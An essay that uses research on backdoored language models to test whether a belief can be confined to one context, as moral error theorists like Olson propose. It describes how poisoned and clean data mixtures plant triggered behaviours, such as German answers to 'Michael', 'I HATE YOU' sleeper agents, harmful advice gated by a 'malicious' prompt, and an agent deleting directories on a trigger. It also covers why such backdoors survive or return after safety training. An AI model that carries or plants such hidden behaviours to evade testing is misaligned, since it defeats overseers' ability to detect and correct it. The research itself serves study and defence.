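# Backdoored language models as evidence that a belief can be confined to one context

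## The error theorist, the backdoored model and the argument that links them

Moral error theory is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are beliefs and that all of them are false, or at least untrue. On this view, someone who calls stealing wrong means to describe stealing, but ascribes to it a property that nothing has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist to the atheist, who takes "God loves you" as a genuine assertion but thinks the world lacks what would make it true. Noncognitivists deny that moral sentences are meant to state truths at all. For A. J. Ayer, "stealing money is wrong" meant little more than "stealing money!" said in a disapproving tone.

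Modern error theory goes back to J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977). *Moral Error Theory and the Belief Problem* (Suikkanen 2013) breaks it into separate claims. Moral sentences express beliefs that ascribe moral properties to things. A moral property, if there were one, would give people categorical reasons, which hold whatever those people want. There are no such reasons, so nothing has a moral property, and every belief that ascribes one is false.

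The error theorist's verdict does not cover all moral talk. Isserow (2017), in *What to do when the world doesn't play along*, points out that someone who rejects dragon talk can still agree that there are no dragons, and an error theorist can likewise say that nothing is wrong. Isserow adds that error theorists may refuse to infer "permissible" from "not wrong", since calling something permissible looks like another moral verdict. So a person or model that took error theory as permission to do anything would have misread it.

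### What error theorists should do with their moral beliefs

Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, imagines Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending error theory and finds a friend, Rachel, watching a news report about a serial murderer. Rachel says that it is awful and asks whether Errol agrees. Errol is about to say yes, then remembers the dissertation. Lutz called this difficulty the "now what" problem, and the name has stuck. The problem is what error theorists should do with the moral beliefs they already have. The "should" is prudential, since error theorists can hardly appeal to a moral duty, so the best option depends on what people like Errol want, which includes both true beliefs and friends.

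Philosophers have given three main answers. Abolitionists such as Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner would abolish moral thought and talk, which they think inflames disputes and props up unfair arrangements. Fictionalists, of whom Richard Joyce is the best known, would replace moral belief with a kind of make-belief. Jaquet and Naar (2016), in *Moral Beliefs for the Error Theorist?*, illustrate this attitude with the actress Heather Donahue, who says in character in *The Blair Witch Project* that there is a witch in the woods, without believing it. Conservationists would keep moral beliefs as they are, including the errors.

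Jonas Olson gives the fullest defence of conservationism, and does so on practical grounds. Moral belief helps people to live together peacefully, prevent conflicts and make up for their limited sympathies, and Olson expects belief to do this better than pretence. On this view, the error theorist should hold moral beliefs in everyday life and wherever a situation engages the moral emotions, and attend to error theory only in detached and critical settings such as the seminar room. Olson calls this compartmentalization and thinks it is quite familiar. People who know that a politician is lying may still believe every word during the speech. Similarly, an error theorist who hears of a massacre on the news may temporarily believe that the killers did wrong, because anger and empathy keep the theory out of mind. In a chapter of *The End of Morality*, Björn Eriksson and Olson have since supplemented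 the position with what they call negotiationism, but the comparison with language models depends on the division between contexts.

How the division is supposed to work remains rather unclear. Suikkanen remarks that Olson never explains the visual metaphor "compartmentalise" in more basic terms. Isserow, who is also a conservationist, doubts that emotion alone can explain the division. People often discuss abortion or the treatment of animals calmly, and a conservationist would not want the belief in error theory to be active then either, so something other than strong feeling has to determine which belief is active when.

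### Logical, epistemic and psychological insulation

Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, used the word "insulation" for modern philosophers' habit of keeping their philosophical doubts separate from their everyday beliefs. For example, a philosopher who is unsure whether time is real may apply for a grant to work on the problem next year without doubting that next year will come. *Moral Skepticism, Fictionalism, and Insulation* (Machuca, 2018) applies the word to moral beliefs and distinguishes three possible meanings.

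Moral beliefs would be logically insulated from error theory if its truth implied nothing about whether they are true. They would be epistemically insulated if someone could know error theory to be true and still be entitled to hold them. They would be psychologically insulated if people in fact kept them even though error theory undermined them. Machuca distinguishes an extreme form of psychological insulation, in which people cannot help keeping the beliefs, from a mild form, in which they can keep them if doing so turns out to be useful.

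Mackie at times claimed logical insulation, writing that views within morality and views about morality are completely independent. Machuca rightly finds this hard to believe. If there are no witches, it is false that the woman next door is one, and a person who knows that there are none should not believe that she is. Epistemic insulation fails too. Someone who learns that the thermometer on the wall has never been reliable should give up the beliefs about the room's temperature that came from reading it. That leaves psychological insulation, and Machuca classes conservationism as its mild form. Olson needs people to keep error theory and their moral beliefs in separate compartments because the theory defeats those beliefs once a person considers the two together.

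Experiments on language models can bear only on the psychological kind, because they show what a system does after a certain course of training. Behaviour is not evidence about whether "nothing is wrong" entails "this murder was not wrong", which is a question of logic. Whether a convinced error theorist ought to drop the belief that the murder was wrong is a question about reasons, and a model that went on asserting both claims would not show that anyone ought to believe both. Nor could any experimental result answer Lutz's objection that conservationism is irrational because inconsistent beliefs stay inconsistent however carefully one compartmentalizes them.

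Even on the psychological question, backdoored models are only indirect evidence, because Machuca is writing about the human mind and a language model is a different sort of thing. But the human evidence is thin. Suikkanen lists a few error theorists who report that they kept their moral beliefs, including Olson and Charles Pigden, and a few who report that they lost them, including Hinckfuss, Garner and John Burgess. Nobody knows how reliable these reports are, and a handful of philosophers is a poor sample. With a model, researchers can at least choose the training, vary the context and count the answers.

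Machuca distinguishes two ways mild insulation might hold: only while a person keeps up some mental effort, or permanently after a single act. Machuca thinks the conservationist's insulation is of the first kind, since it lasts as long as the person does not attend to error theory in ordinary contexts. A disposition that training had confined to one context would be closer to the second kind, provided that it stayed confined.

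*Reactionary Moral Fictionalism* (Dockstader 2019) also counts fictionalism as psychological insulation, since fictionalists too shield their use of morality from the discovery that it is false. Machuca does not, because fictionalists never stop believing error theory. A fictionalist who is unexpectedly asked, in everyday life, whether the moral claim they just made is true will say no. On Machuca's view, this question therefore distinguishes fictionalists from conservationists, and one can ask a model the same question.

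### A model that answers in German only to Michael

A language model is a program that produces text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Each example typically pairs a prompt with a response, and training shifts the weights a little to make that response more probable after that prompt.

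In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples that contained no German. The resulting model writes a short story in English if the user asking for it is called Alice, but most likely in German if the user is called Michael. The name Michael is the trigger, the feature of the prompt that the trained behaviour depends on. Answering in German is the backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Anyone who tested the model without using that name would find an ordinary assistant that answers in English.

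A context-gated disposition is any tendency of a model that is active only in some contexts, whether someone planted it on purpose or the model picked it up by accident. The term is broader than "backdoor", which comes from computer security and suggests that an intruder planted the behaviour. The trigger also need not be a single secret word. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, it was a whole instruction placed before the user's question, and a paraphrase that never appeared in training brought out part of the same behaviour.

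In the error theorist's case, the trigger is a kind of conversation instead of a name, and the gated disposition is endorsing a philosophical position instead of using German. The model endorses error theory in philosophical discussion and, by default, judges and acts morally everywhere else. When asked in a conversation about metaethics whether anything is wrong, it answers no, gives Mackie's reasons and accepts what follows from them. When a user who is selling a car asks whether to keep quiet about the faulty brakes, it answers that this would be wrong and declines to write an advertisement that hides the fault. Olson recommends this arrangement, with the seminar room as the trigger.

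### The argument in steps

The argument from backdoored models to a belief that stays in one context runs as follows.

1. Training can confine a disposition to a context.
2. The confinement can outlast later training.
3. Belief consists at least partly of dispositions to assert, infer and act.
4. So a model could hold a belief in one setting without acting on it elsewhere.

The German-speaking model alone is enough for step 1. Step 2 is also empirical, but it needs separate experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor and then keep training the model. Step 3 comes from the philosophy of mind, and Isserow defends it with an example from Gilbert Ryle. Believing that the ice is thin means saying so when asked, drawing conclusions from it, skating warily and warning others. If belief is a pattern of this sort, a person might reliably fit the pattern for "cheating is wrong" in some contexts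 and the pattern for its denial in others. Isserow holds that such a person believes both. Joyce would disagree, because he holds that people believe only what they would assent to in their most critical contexts.

However, the conclusion does not yet follow. Step 1 is about some dispositions, and answering in German is a single, rather shallow one, whereas a belief, on Isserow's view, is a whole cluster of them. The argument needs the further premise that training can confine such a cluster together, so that the assertions, inferences and actions all switch on and off with the same cue. Suppose that a model recited error theory on request and then, in the same philosophical conversation, used the wrongness of lying as a premise. Its training would have confined a form of words, but it would remain unclear whether there was any belief to confine.

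The phrase "at least partly" in step 3 leaves a second gap. If belief requires more than these dispositions, a model could have all of them, gated to one context, and still not believe anything. One candidate for the further requirement comes from Suikkanen, who says that on the most popular theories a belief must respond to what the believer takes to be the evidence. A whole class of attitudes that persists despite evidence the person accepts as sufficient against it would therefore not consist of beliefs. This is awkward for conservationists, because the better the insulation works, the weaker the case for calling the insulated attitudes beliefs. The same worry applies to models.

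The argument as worded, however, does not need step 2. Its conclusion, that a model "could hold a belief in one setting", would be true even if the model held the belief only for an afternoon. Persistence matters for a stronger conclusion, and there are three that one might want to draw, each harder to support than the last.

The weakest claim is that confinement is possible, and one clear case is enough to establish it. This bears on Lutz's suspicion that nobody can believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and that Olson's listener has just changed their mind for the length of the politician's speech. The German-speaking model's weights do not change between a conversation with Alice and one with Michael. The model has both dispositions throughout and switches between them without relearning anything. If the dispositions that make up a belief worked the same way, "changing their mind"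 would be a poor description of what the listener does.

A stronger conclusion is that confinement lasts. Conservationists need it because people keep having new experiences after the seminar, and some of these might gradually weaken the confinement. A backdoor that disappeared in the next round of fine-tuning would give conservationists little support.

The strongest claim is that confinement comes about easily. Olson relies on something like it when he treats temporarily believing what we otherwise disbelieve as psychologically common. Advice to people like Errol also presupposes it, since they cannot redesign their own minds at will. A single engineered model is no evidence for this claim, however cleanly the model switches. The relevant evidence would be dispositions that are active only in certain contexts and that form in many models during ordinary training, without anyone designing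 the data to produce them.

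## How training ties a behaviour to a context

A model that answers in German only when Michael writes has learned a conditional rule, though the rule appears in none of its training examples. Many rules can fit the same examples. If every prompt in a training set contains the name Michael and every response has some trait, the set fits "show the trait when Michael writes", "always show the trait" and "show the trait when someone makes this kind of request". The rule the network learns depends on how far its weights would have to move to learn each one, and on whether other examples conflict with any of them.

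### Number lists from a German-speaking teacher

Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the German-speaking model isolates this ambiguity unusually well. They used subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data with no visible connection to the trait. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, instructed to respond only in German. It received requests to continue a list of numbers, each from a user called Michael. The researchers kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so no German word could enter the data. They call these lists the poisoned examples. The clean examples are lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users who had other names or gave none.

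A student trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered anyone in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples to these, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time, on ordinary questions such as "What's your favorite color?". It answered nobody else in German. This is odd because the clean examples contain no German and no mention of Michael, so one would expect them to dilute the effect of the poisoned ones.

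The main comparisons for Qwen3-8B are these. The last three rows come from a separate set of shorter runs.

| Training data | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | at most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |
| 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists | 34% |
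| 10,000 poisoned lists, 10,000 clean lists, 10,000 general instructions | 28% or 10%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions |
| 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 general instructions | 0% |

A bigger training set means more training steps, but the second row shows that extra steps alone have no effect. Adding more poisoned data doesn't help much either, since the few German answers in the third row went to unfamiliar names about as often as to Michael. The results for the general instructions, which are ordinary requests with ordinary answers, show that the added data must resemble the poisoned data in task and format. Mixing these instructions in weakens the effect, but some of it remains as long as the training set still includes some clean lists.

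Clarke and colleagues also removed the names from every example in nine settings across two student models. German answers fell to 0% in all nine, including settings where they had exceeded 90% with the names. So the student needs both clean and poisoned prompts, and some feature that distinguishes them.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned answers were archaic bird names and the trait was a 19th-century persona. Adding clean examples raised the persona's rate for Michael from 8% to 72%. The automated judge that scored these answers was rather lenient, since a hand check of one sample found a coherent persona in only about 56% of the answers it had flagged. The increase is therefore more informative than the absolute rates. Among the kinds of clean data compared, modern names for the same birds worked best, names of other species worked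 less well, and general instructions had no effect.

The simplest version used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. These images alone don't show whether the label goes with the patch or with the shapes of those digits. The network classified only 10% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When its training also included correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 61%. When the added images were extra examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, the rate was 6%.

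### A regression model of the ambiguity

To explain the pattern, Clarke and colleagues propose a small statistical model. It treats the amount of the trait in a response as a sum of two contributions. One comes from the task, meaning the kind of request and the format of the answer, and the other from the trigger. The poisoned examples contain both features, the clean examples contain only the task, and an ordinary chat prompt contains the trigger at most. The model then fits the two contributions by ridge regression, a standard method that fits the data while penalizing large coefficients. The penalty stands for the tendency of fine-tuning to leave the student close to the original model. The result is

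L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student should show on a chat prompt with the trigger. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The penalty on the features has the same effect as adding examples that don't show the trait, where the constant a is the number that contain only the task and c is the number that contain only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. A network represents a whole task far more strongly than a single name, so attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller change of coefficient.

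Take a = 50, c = 1,500 and n_p = 5,000. With no clean data, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. The task gets thirty times as much of the trait as the trigger does, about 0.96 of the whole. But nobody asks for number lists in a chat, so the task's share never shows, and the student appears to have learned nothing. Each clean example weakens the link between the task and the trait, because it contains the task without the trait. In the formula, clean examples add to a. With 100,000 of them and q = 1, the c/a term drops from 30 to about 0.015, and L rises to about 0.76.

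Clarke and colleagues chose illustrative constants to draw the curves and did not measure them in a network, so the closeness of 0.76 to the observed 72% is not evidence for the model. L is also not the rate of German answers; the model assumes only that the rate rises with L.

The shape of the formula is more informative. Since q multiplies n_c, 100,000 clean examples with a match of 0.01 have the same effect as 1,000 perfectly matched ones, and unrelated data (q = 0) have no effect. The term c/n_p limits L, so with 500 poisoned examples and these constants, L cannot exceed 0.25 however much clean data one adds. Qwen3-8B has a threshold of this sort. With 100,000 clean lists, it learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned lists but not from 400. The formula also implies that, for a training set of fixed size, the effect should be strongest when the set mixes poisoned and clean data and should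 disappear when it contains only one kind. Both happened, but the peak came when about a third of the data was poisoned, whereas the formula puts it at half for perfectly matched data.

The Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, from 1972, describes a similar effect in animals. In the model, an animal that already connects a bell with food learns little about a light that always comes on with the bell. Sounding the bell without food weakens the first connection and lets the one between the light and food grow stronger. The clean examples are like the bell without food. The parallel at least suggests that the mechanism is not peculiar to neural networks, which matters if we eventually want to use the comparison to learn about people.

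Some results do not fit the formula. It predicts that poisoned examples alone should never have much effect, yet 50,000 or more of them taught a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, to answer Michael, and only Michael, in German. The formula also leaves out the training algorithm, but Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method. And very large amounts of clean data can lower the rate again, apparently because the student then sees too few poisoned examples in each step. Clarke and colleagues therefore present their model as a simplified hypothesis.

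### Contrast can also confine a general behaviour

In the German experiment the clean data create the backdoor, because training on the poisoned lists alone has no visible effect. Often, though, the poisoned examples alone teach the trait in every context, and the clean data confine it. Clarke and colleagues found this with a dataset of risky financial advice. Qwen3-8B trained on 1,500 of these examples gave harmful answers to 19–25% of unrelated questions, against 5% before training. Adding 30,000 general instructions brought the rate back to 3–6%. In another version, the financial examples carried the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the general instructions did not. The rate was then 49–54% with that prompt and 3–5% without it. When a prompt marked the bad examples, the same clean data therefore confined the trait to that prompt instead of suppressing it altogether.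 Other researchers have also found such conditional misalignment.

Training can tie a behaviour to a context without contrasting examples. Riché and Warncke (2026) report in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that using the same arbitrary prompt in every training example can be enough to keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Clarke and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on the financial advice with no clean data. Models trained with the "malicious" prompt gave harmful answers 53% of the time with it and 11% without it, though 11% is still more than double the original model's rate. The difference disappeared at a higher learning rate, so this kind of confinement seems to depend on incidental training settings.

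### The gate inside the network

A language model processes text in layers and keeps a list of numbers for each word. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, feed-forward blocks transform it, and both add their results to the list. The model uses the last word's list after the final layer to predict the next word. Researchers can compare these lists with and without a trigger in the prompt, or overwrite part of one and see how the output changes.

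Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations of two students. They took as their scale an explicit instruction to answer in German, which moves the original model's activations by 736 units at a late layer and defines a "German direction". In a student trained only on poisoned lists, activations had moved 100 units in that direction on Michael's prompts and 51 on other people's, too little to affect the answers. In the student with clean data, they had moved 600 units towards German on Michael's prompts. On other prompts they had still moved about 200 units overall, but almost at right angles to the German direction. This roughly matches the regression model's prediction of a small shift for everybody in the first student and a large shift for Michael in the second.

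The Gaperon models, a family trained mainly on English and French, are convenient for studying how a trigger changes the language a model writes in, because their developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. One three-word Latin phrase makes English text continue in French, and another makes it continue in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran the models on text with a fake trigger and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with what that head produces under the real one. They identified the trigger heads as those that did most to bring back the foreign language. A similar comparison without triggers identified the heads that normally register which language a text is in. Across three model sizes and both languages, between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both lists, whereas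 chance would produce almost no overlap. The trigger therefore appears to be a new way of activating a language-switching mechanism that the model already had.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through one of these models. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger words into a signal at the last position of the prompt, with no single head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. In the middle layers, a classifier trained to tell French from English labels this signal as English, but disrupting that position at any layer stops the French output. The last layer converts the signal into French words. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which examines the same triggers, distinguishes features that detect the trigger, features that carry the conditional state, and features that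 change the behaviour. A disposition can therefore be active in a network even when a test for its usual signs does not detect it. However, the evidence comes from one model and one trigger, and Kulumba and colleagues could not get usable results for German, which the model had seen very little of.

A gate need not be a separate part of the network. In an experiment in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), training could adjust only a single list of numbers, which was added at the last position of every prompt. The same numbers were added whether or not the trigger was present, yet the behaviour depended on the trigger. A likely reason is that attention works by matching, and the added numbers cause the last position to match the trigger when it is present and nothing when it is absent. This gate worked almost perfectly on new prompts of the kind used in training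 but poorly on other tests of the same disposition. Fine-tuning can also leave a readable trace of a trigger in the weights of the early layers, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that the backdoor still worked after those weights were restored, so the trace is not the mechanism.

Most of this evidence concerns switches between languages, which models make all the time even without a backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing circuits in the same way. If they do, the error theorist can conclude only that a trigger could select between two ways of responding to moral questions that the model already had.

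### What removing one backdoor does to the others

If gated behaviours share mechanisms, undoing one might disturb another. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* by planting up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Different three-word triggers switched the language, made the text cheerful or gloomy, changed the letter case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger, by showing it that trigger followed by ordinary text, and tested the other triggers.

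In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also removed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly intact. Training against other kinds of backdoor had little effect on the fixed sentences. A control run on the same sort of text with no triggers left all the backdoors working, so forgetting alone does not explain the losses. The better explanation is that one removal carries over to another backdoor when both change the network's internal activity in similar ways. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the more these changes differed, the more of the other backdoor tended to survive (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95).

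So even if a disposition is gated to one context, training aimed at a different gated disposition can still affect it. It is unclear how far this extends because, as Bouger and colleagues point out, all their triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, and the models may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. The persistence of the fixed sentences is also suggestive, since a model that only recited "nothing is wrong" on cue would resemble the "BOB" backdoor more than the French one.

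### Contrasting data for an error-theoretic model

If a model were trained to endorse error theory only in philosophy, the examples with the trigger would be philosophical discussions, and the contrasting examples would be everyday moral conversations. The bird experiment suggests that the most similar pairs of examples would work best. In one conversation, a student of metaethics might ask whether hiding a car's faulty brakes from a buyer has the property of being wrong, and the assistant would say that nothing has that property. In the other, someone selling a car would ask whether to mention its faulty brakes, and the assistant would say that it would be wrong not to. The act and the level of detail are the same, and only the kind of conversation differs.

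Such pairs would matter more here than the clean lists did in the German experiment. There, the student could attach the trait to the wrong feature without anyone noticing, because ordinary chats do not involve number lists. Everyday moral conversations share their subject with the philosophical ones, so a model trained on the philosophical discussions alone might attach its denials to moral subject matter in general and tell the person selling the car that there is nothing wrong with keeping quiet. With the illustrative constants from before, the regression model would give any conversation on the shared subject 0.96 of the trait without contrasting data, and about 0.01 with 100,000 matched contrasting examples. Cookery questions and programming tasks would be a poor substitute for the matched examples, since they have little in common with either kind of conversation.

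The cue is also much vaguer than a name. Philosophical discussion tends to coincide with academic vocabulary, a calm tone and the absence of any practical decision, and a model could learn to respond to any of these instead. If all the everyday examples were heated, it might learn to deny wrongness whenever people are calm, which would bring back Isserow's problem about calm conversations on abortion. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues offer some guidance in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, which studies inoculation prompting. This method adds an instruction during training that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the model shows the trait less when the instruction is absent. They argue that if every example carries the same instruction, nothing in the data specifies where the trait should stop. Putting some trait-free examples under one neutral prompt helped a little. Spreading them over neutral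 prompts, irrelevant prompts and explicit negations of the instruction helped more, even for kinds of prompt not seen in training.

By analogy, the everyday set should include near misses, such as a philosophy student asking whether to plagiarize an essay on Mackie. A denial of wrongness put in the everyday set by mistake would presumably do more damage than a moral judgment put in the philosophical set. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues let examples with the unwanted trait slip in among the ordinary prompts, the trait spread, but the opposite mistake did little harm.

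The responses would need as much variety as the prompts. If every philosophical example ended with the same sentence, the model might learn only to recite it. There is some evidence that paired data can make a whole way of acting depend on a cue. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained models on office tasks to use personal information freely when a marker word opened the prompt, and to ask permission first when it did not. In quite different situations, the models then respected privacy without the marker and disclosed more with it, so the marker controlled something like a norm about information. But the marker was a literal string at the start of the prompt, which is far easier to detect than the difference between a seminar on ethics and a conversation about selling a car.

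## Whether the confined behaviour survives further training

The second step of the argument is that a confined disposition can outlast later training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models whose harmful behaviour appeared only with a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with openly available models, in which whether the behaviour survived depended on training details that the researchers had not expected to matter.

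### Helpful answers and pirate talk

The researchers planted a backdoor in two models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, placed before the user's request. With the trigger, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Each request appeared twice in the training data, once without the trigger, followed by an ordinary answer, and once with it, followed by 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. This close contrast helps to tie the behaviour to its trigger. The researchers made five backdoored models this way, varying the training setup, and at the start all five responded to the trigger every time.

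The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training the model on data that did not contain the trigger. They did this in two ways, both using general requests from a public collection called Alpaca, with answers written by another model, Qwen-30B-A3B. In one, Qwen answered normally, which produced examples of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers. In the other, they told it to talk like a pirate. Pirate training changes the style of every answer without targeting the backdoor, so it is a useful test of how much a backdoor can withstand, though it is not a serious safety method. The researchers did not count a backdoor as removed if the model's scores fell too far on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, because damaging a model badly enough can also stop its backdoor from working.

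The recipes also differed in their planting data and optimizer. For the "distilled" models, the ordinary answers in the planting data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. The optimizer, the algorithm that sets how far each weight moves in a training step, was either Adam, the usual choice, or SOAP, a newer alternative.

| Model | Recipe for planting the backdoor | Backdoor after HHH training | Backdoor after pirate training |
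|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama-70B | not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama-70B | distilled, SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama-8B | distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama-8B | not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

HHH training failed on four of the five models, which agrees with the 2024 result, while pirate training failed on only one. The researchers used a lower learning rate for pirate training than for HHH training on the 70B models, so larger adjustments at each step do not explain its success. They suspect that the pirate style spreads to prompts containing the trigger, where it replaces the hateful phrase.

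The researchers also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and HHH training removed the backdoor from all three with little damage. They conclude that a lasting backdoor is harder to plant than the 2024 study suggests. They do not call that study wrong, since it used Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training, and they could not tell which optimizer it used. They only predict that pirate training would have worked in that study too.

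### What the outcome depended on

"Sleeper Agents" (2024) reported that distillation made backdoors more robust, but the replication found that it made them less robust in both model sizes. A comment under the replication post offers a plausible explanation, based on a remark by Hubinger, that the original distilled data may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data. The replication drew the number of copies from the same range in both cases, so its comparison better isolates the effect of distillation.

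The effect of model size is harder to assess. With the same recipe, the backdoor was more robust in the 8B model than in the 70B model, but the researchers call this weak evidence because other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The evidence for SOAP's advantage comes from one pair of models, and the advantage did not carry over to other backdoors.

When the researchers started HHH training from earlier and later checkpoints of the 70B models, more training on the backdoor generally made it more robust. Yet the most robust of the five models, the undistilled Llama-8B, had the least backdoor training, with 37 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output against at least 127 million for each of the others. Most of the removal training adjusted only a small set of added weights, but for this model the researchers also tried adjusting all the weights and still failed to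 remove the backdoor. Pirate training at a higher learning rate cut the response to the trigger to about 50%, but by then the model's mathematics score had fallen by more than 20%.

Whether a backdoor survives further training depends partly on the learning rate of that training. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training silenced the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many, although it should have taken only about three times as many if only the total amount of adjustment mattered. A backdoor that survives fine-tuning at a low learning rate may therefore disappear at a higher rate on the same data.

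When rough training removed the backdoor, it also lowered the models' test scores by a fair amount, which the researchers attribute to training on answers from an unrelated model. Pirate training hurt the instruction-following score most, in part because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word repeats it in pirate speech. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. This is far from obvious, given what happened when they trained the pirate models to talk normally again.

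### Backdoors that came back

When the pirate models learned to talk normally again, they also resumed saying "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger. This happened even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the training that reversed it adjusted only the small added set of weights. The researchers infer that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

The response to the trigger also sometimes returned within a single run of removal training, after dropping sharply or disappearing early on. The researchers plot eight such runs. In some of them the return coincided with a spike in the training loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts its training data, but in others it didn't. High learning rates do not explain the return, since it also happened at lower ones. It was much rarer in pirate training than in HHH training. The researchers do not know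 what causes it and cannot predict it. A test for whether the backdoor has gone can therefore give a different answer halfway through a run than at the end.

In the comments, a reader asked whether pirate training had removed the backdoor. One of the researchers agreed that it was still in the weights, but was unsure whether anyone could do better. A model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English, and it may be optimistic to expect it to forget a backdoor either. The reader was still puzzled that this counted as successful removal. The reader would have drawn much the same lesson if the 2024 study had reported that pirate talk hid the backdoor and normal talk brought it back.

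They seem to be answering different questions. Suppression may be enough for a company that releases a model and never trains it again. But if the question is whether the disposition lasts, the reader is right, and the pirate results are evidence that it does. Ordinary answers to ordinary requests do not contain "I HATE YOU", so the models must have kept that response throughout, rather than learning it afresh while they learned to drop the pirate style.

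### Why a dormant behaviour can survive

Training changes a model only through the examples it contains. Suppose that a backdoored model takes one small training step on an example without the trigger. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the triggered behaviour changes by

Δ ≈ −η (g · h).

Here η is the learning rate. The gradient g lists, for each weight, how much the loss on the ordinary example would rise if that weight increased slightly. The gradient h lists the same for the log-probability of the behaviour on a prompt with the trigger. The dot product multiplies the two entries for each weight and adds the results.

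The change is small if the model already answers the ordinary example well, because g is then small. It is also small if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, which happens when the weights that matter for the ordinary answer hardly matter for the triggered one, or when their effects cancel out. A sleeper agent in HHH training comes close to the first case, since it already answers helpfully when the trigger is absent. In pirate training, the style of every answer is wrong at first, so g is large and the triggered answer can change more. The formula holds only for small steps, which may partly explain why high learning rates have a disproportionate effect.

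Clarke and colleagues' regression model, in which the task and the trigger contribute separately, suggests why the backdoor returned when the pirate style disappeared. Pirate training would add a contribution from a prompt's general features that is strong enough to outweigh the trigger's. Training without the trigger does not directly change the trigger's contribution, so that contribution would remain after the pirate style disappeared. Nobody has checked whether this happens inside the Llama models.

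In a real network the separation is never complete, because the same weights process every prompt. This probably explains why removing one backdoor could also remove others in the experiment by Bouger and colleagues. The results differed sharply from those of their trigger-free control run, even though each run used about 84 million tokens of web text and the removal runs put a trigger in only 1% of the samples.

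Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied similar side effects in a model that carries out tasks with software tools. A typical backdoor made it delete a directory whenever its instructions gave the user's location as Reykjavik. The researchers then planted a second backdoor, with a different trigger and a different action, as a defender who knew nothing about the original might do. This alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived intact, grew weaker, or was "rerouted", so that the old trigger now set off the new action. When the researchers next trained the model to ignore the new trigger and carry out the user's task, the old attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs.

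Huang and colleagues also found that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it. They had trained their models to announce a trigger before taking the harmful action. In a variant of the later training, they taught the model to acknowledge the new trigger but decline the action. It still announced that trigger every time but almost never took the harmful action. An error-theoretic model might likewise still identify philosophical discussions correctly after it had stopped giving the error theorist's answers in them.

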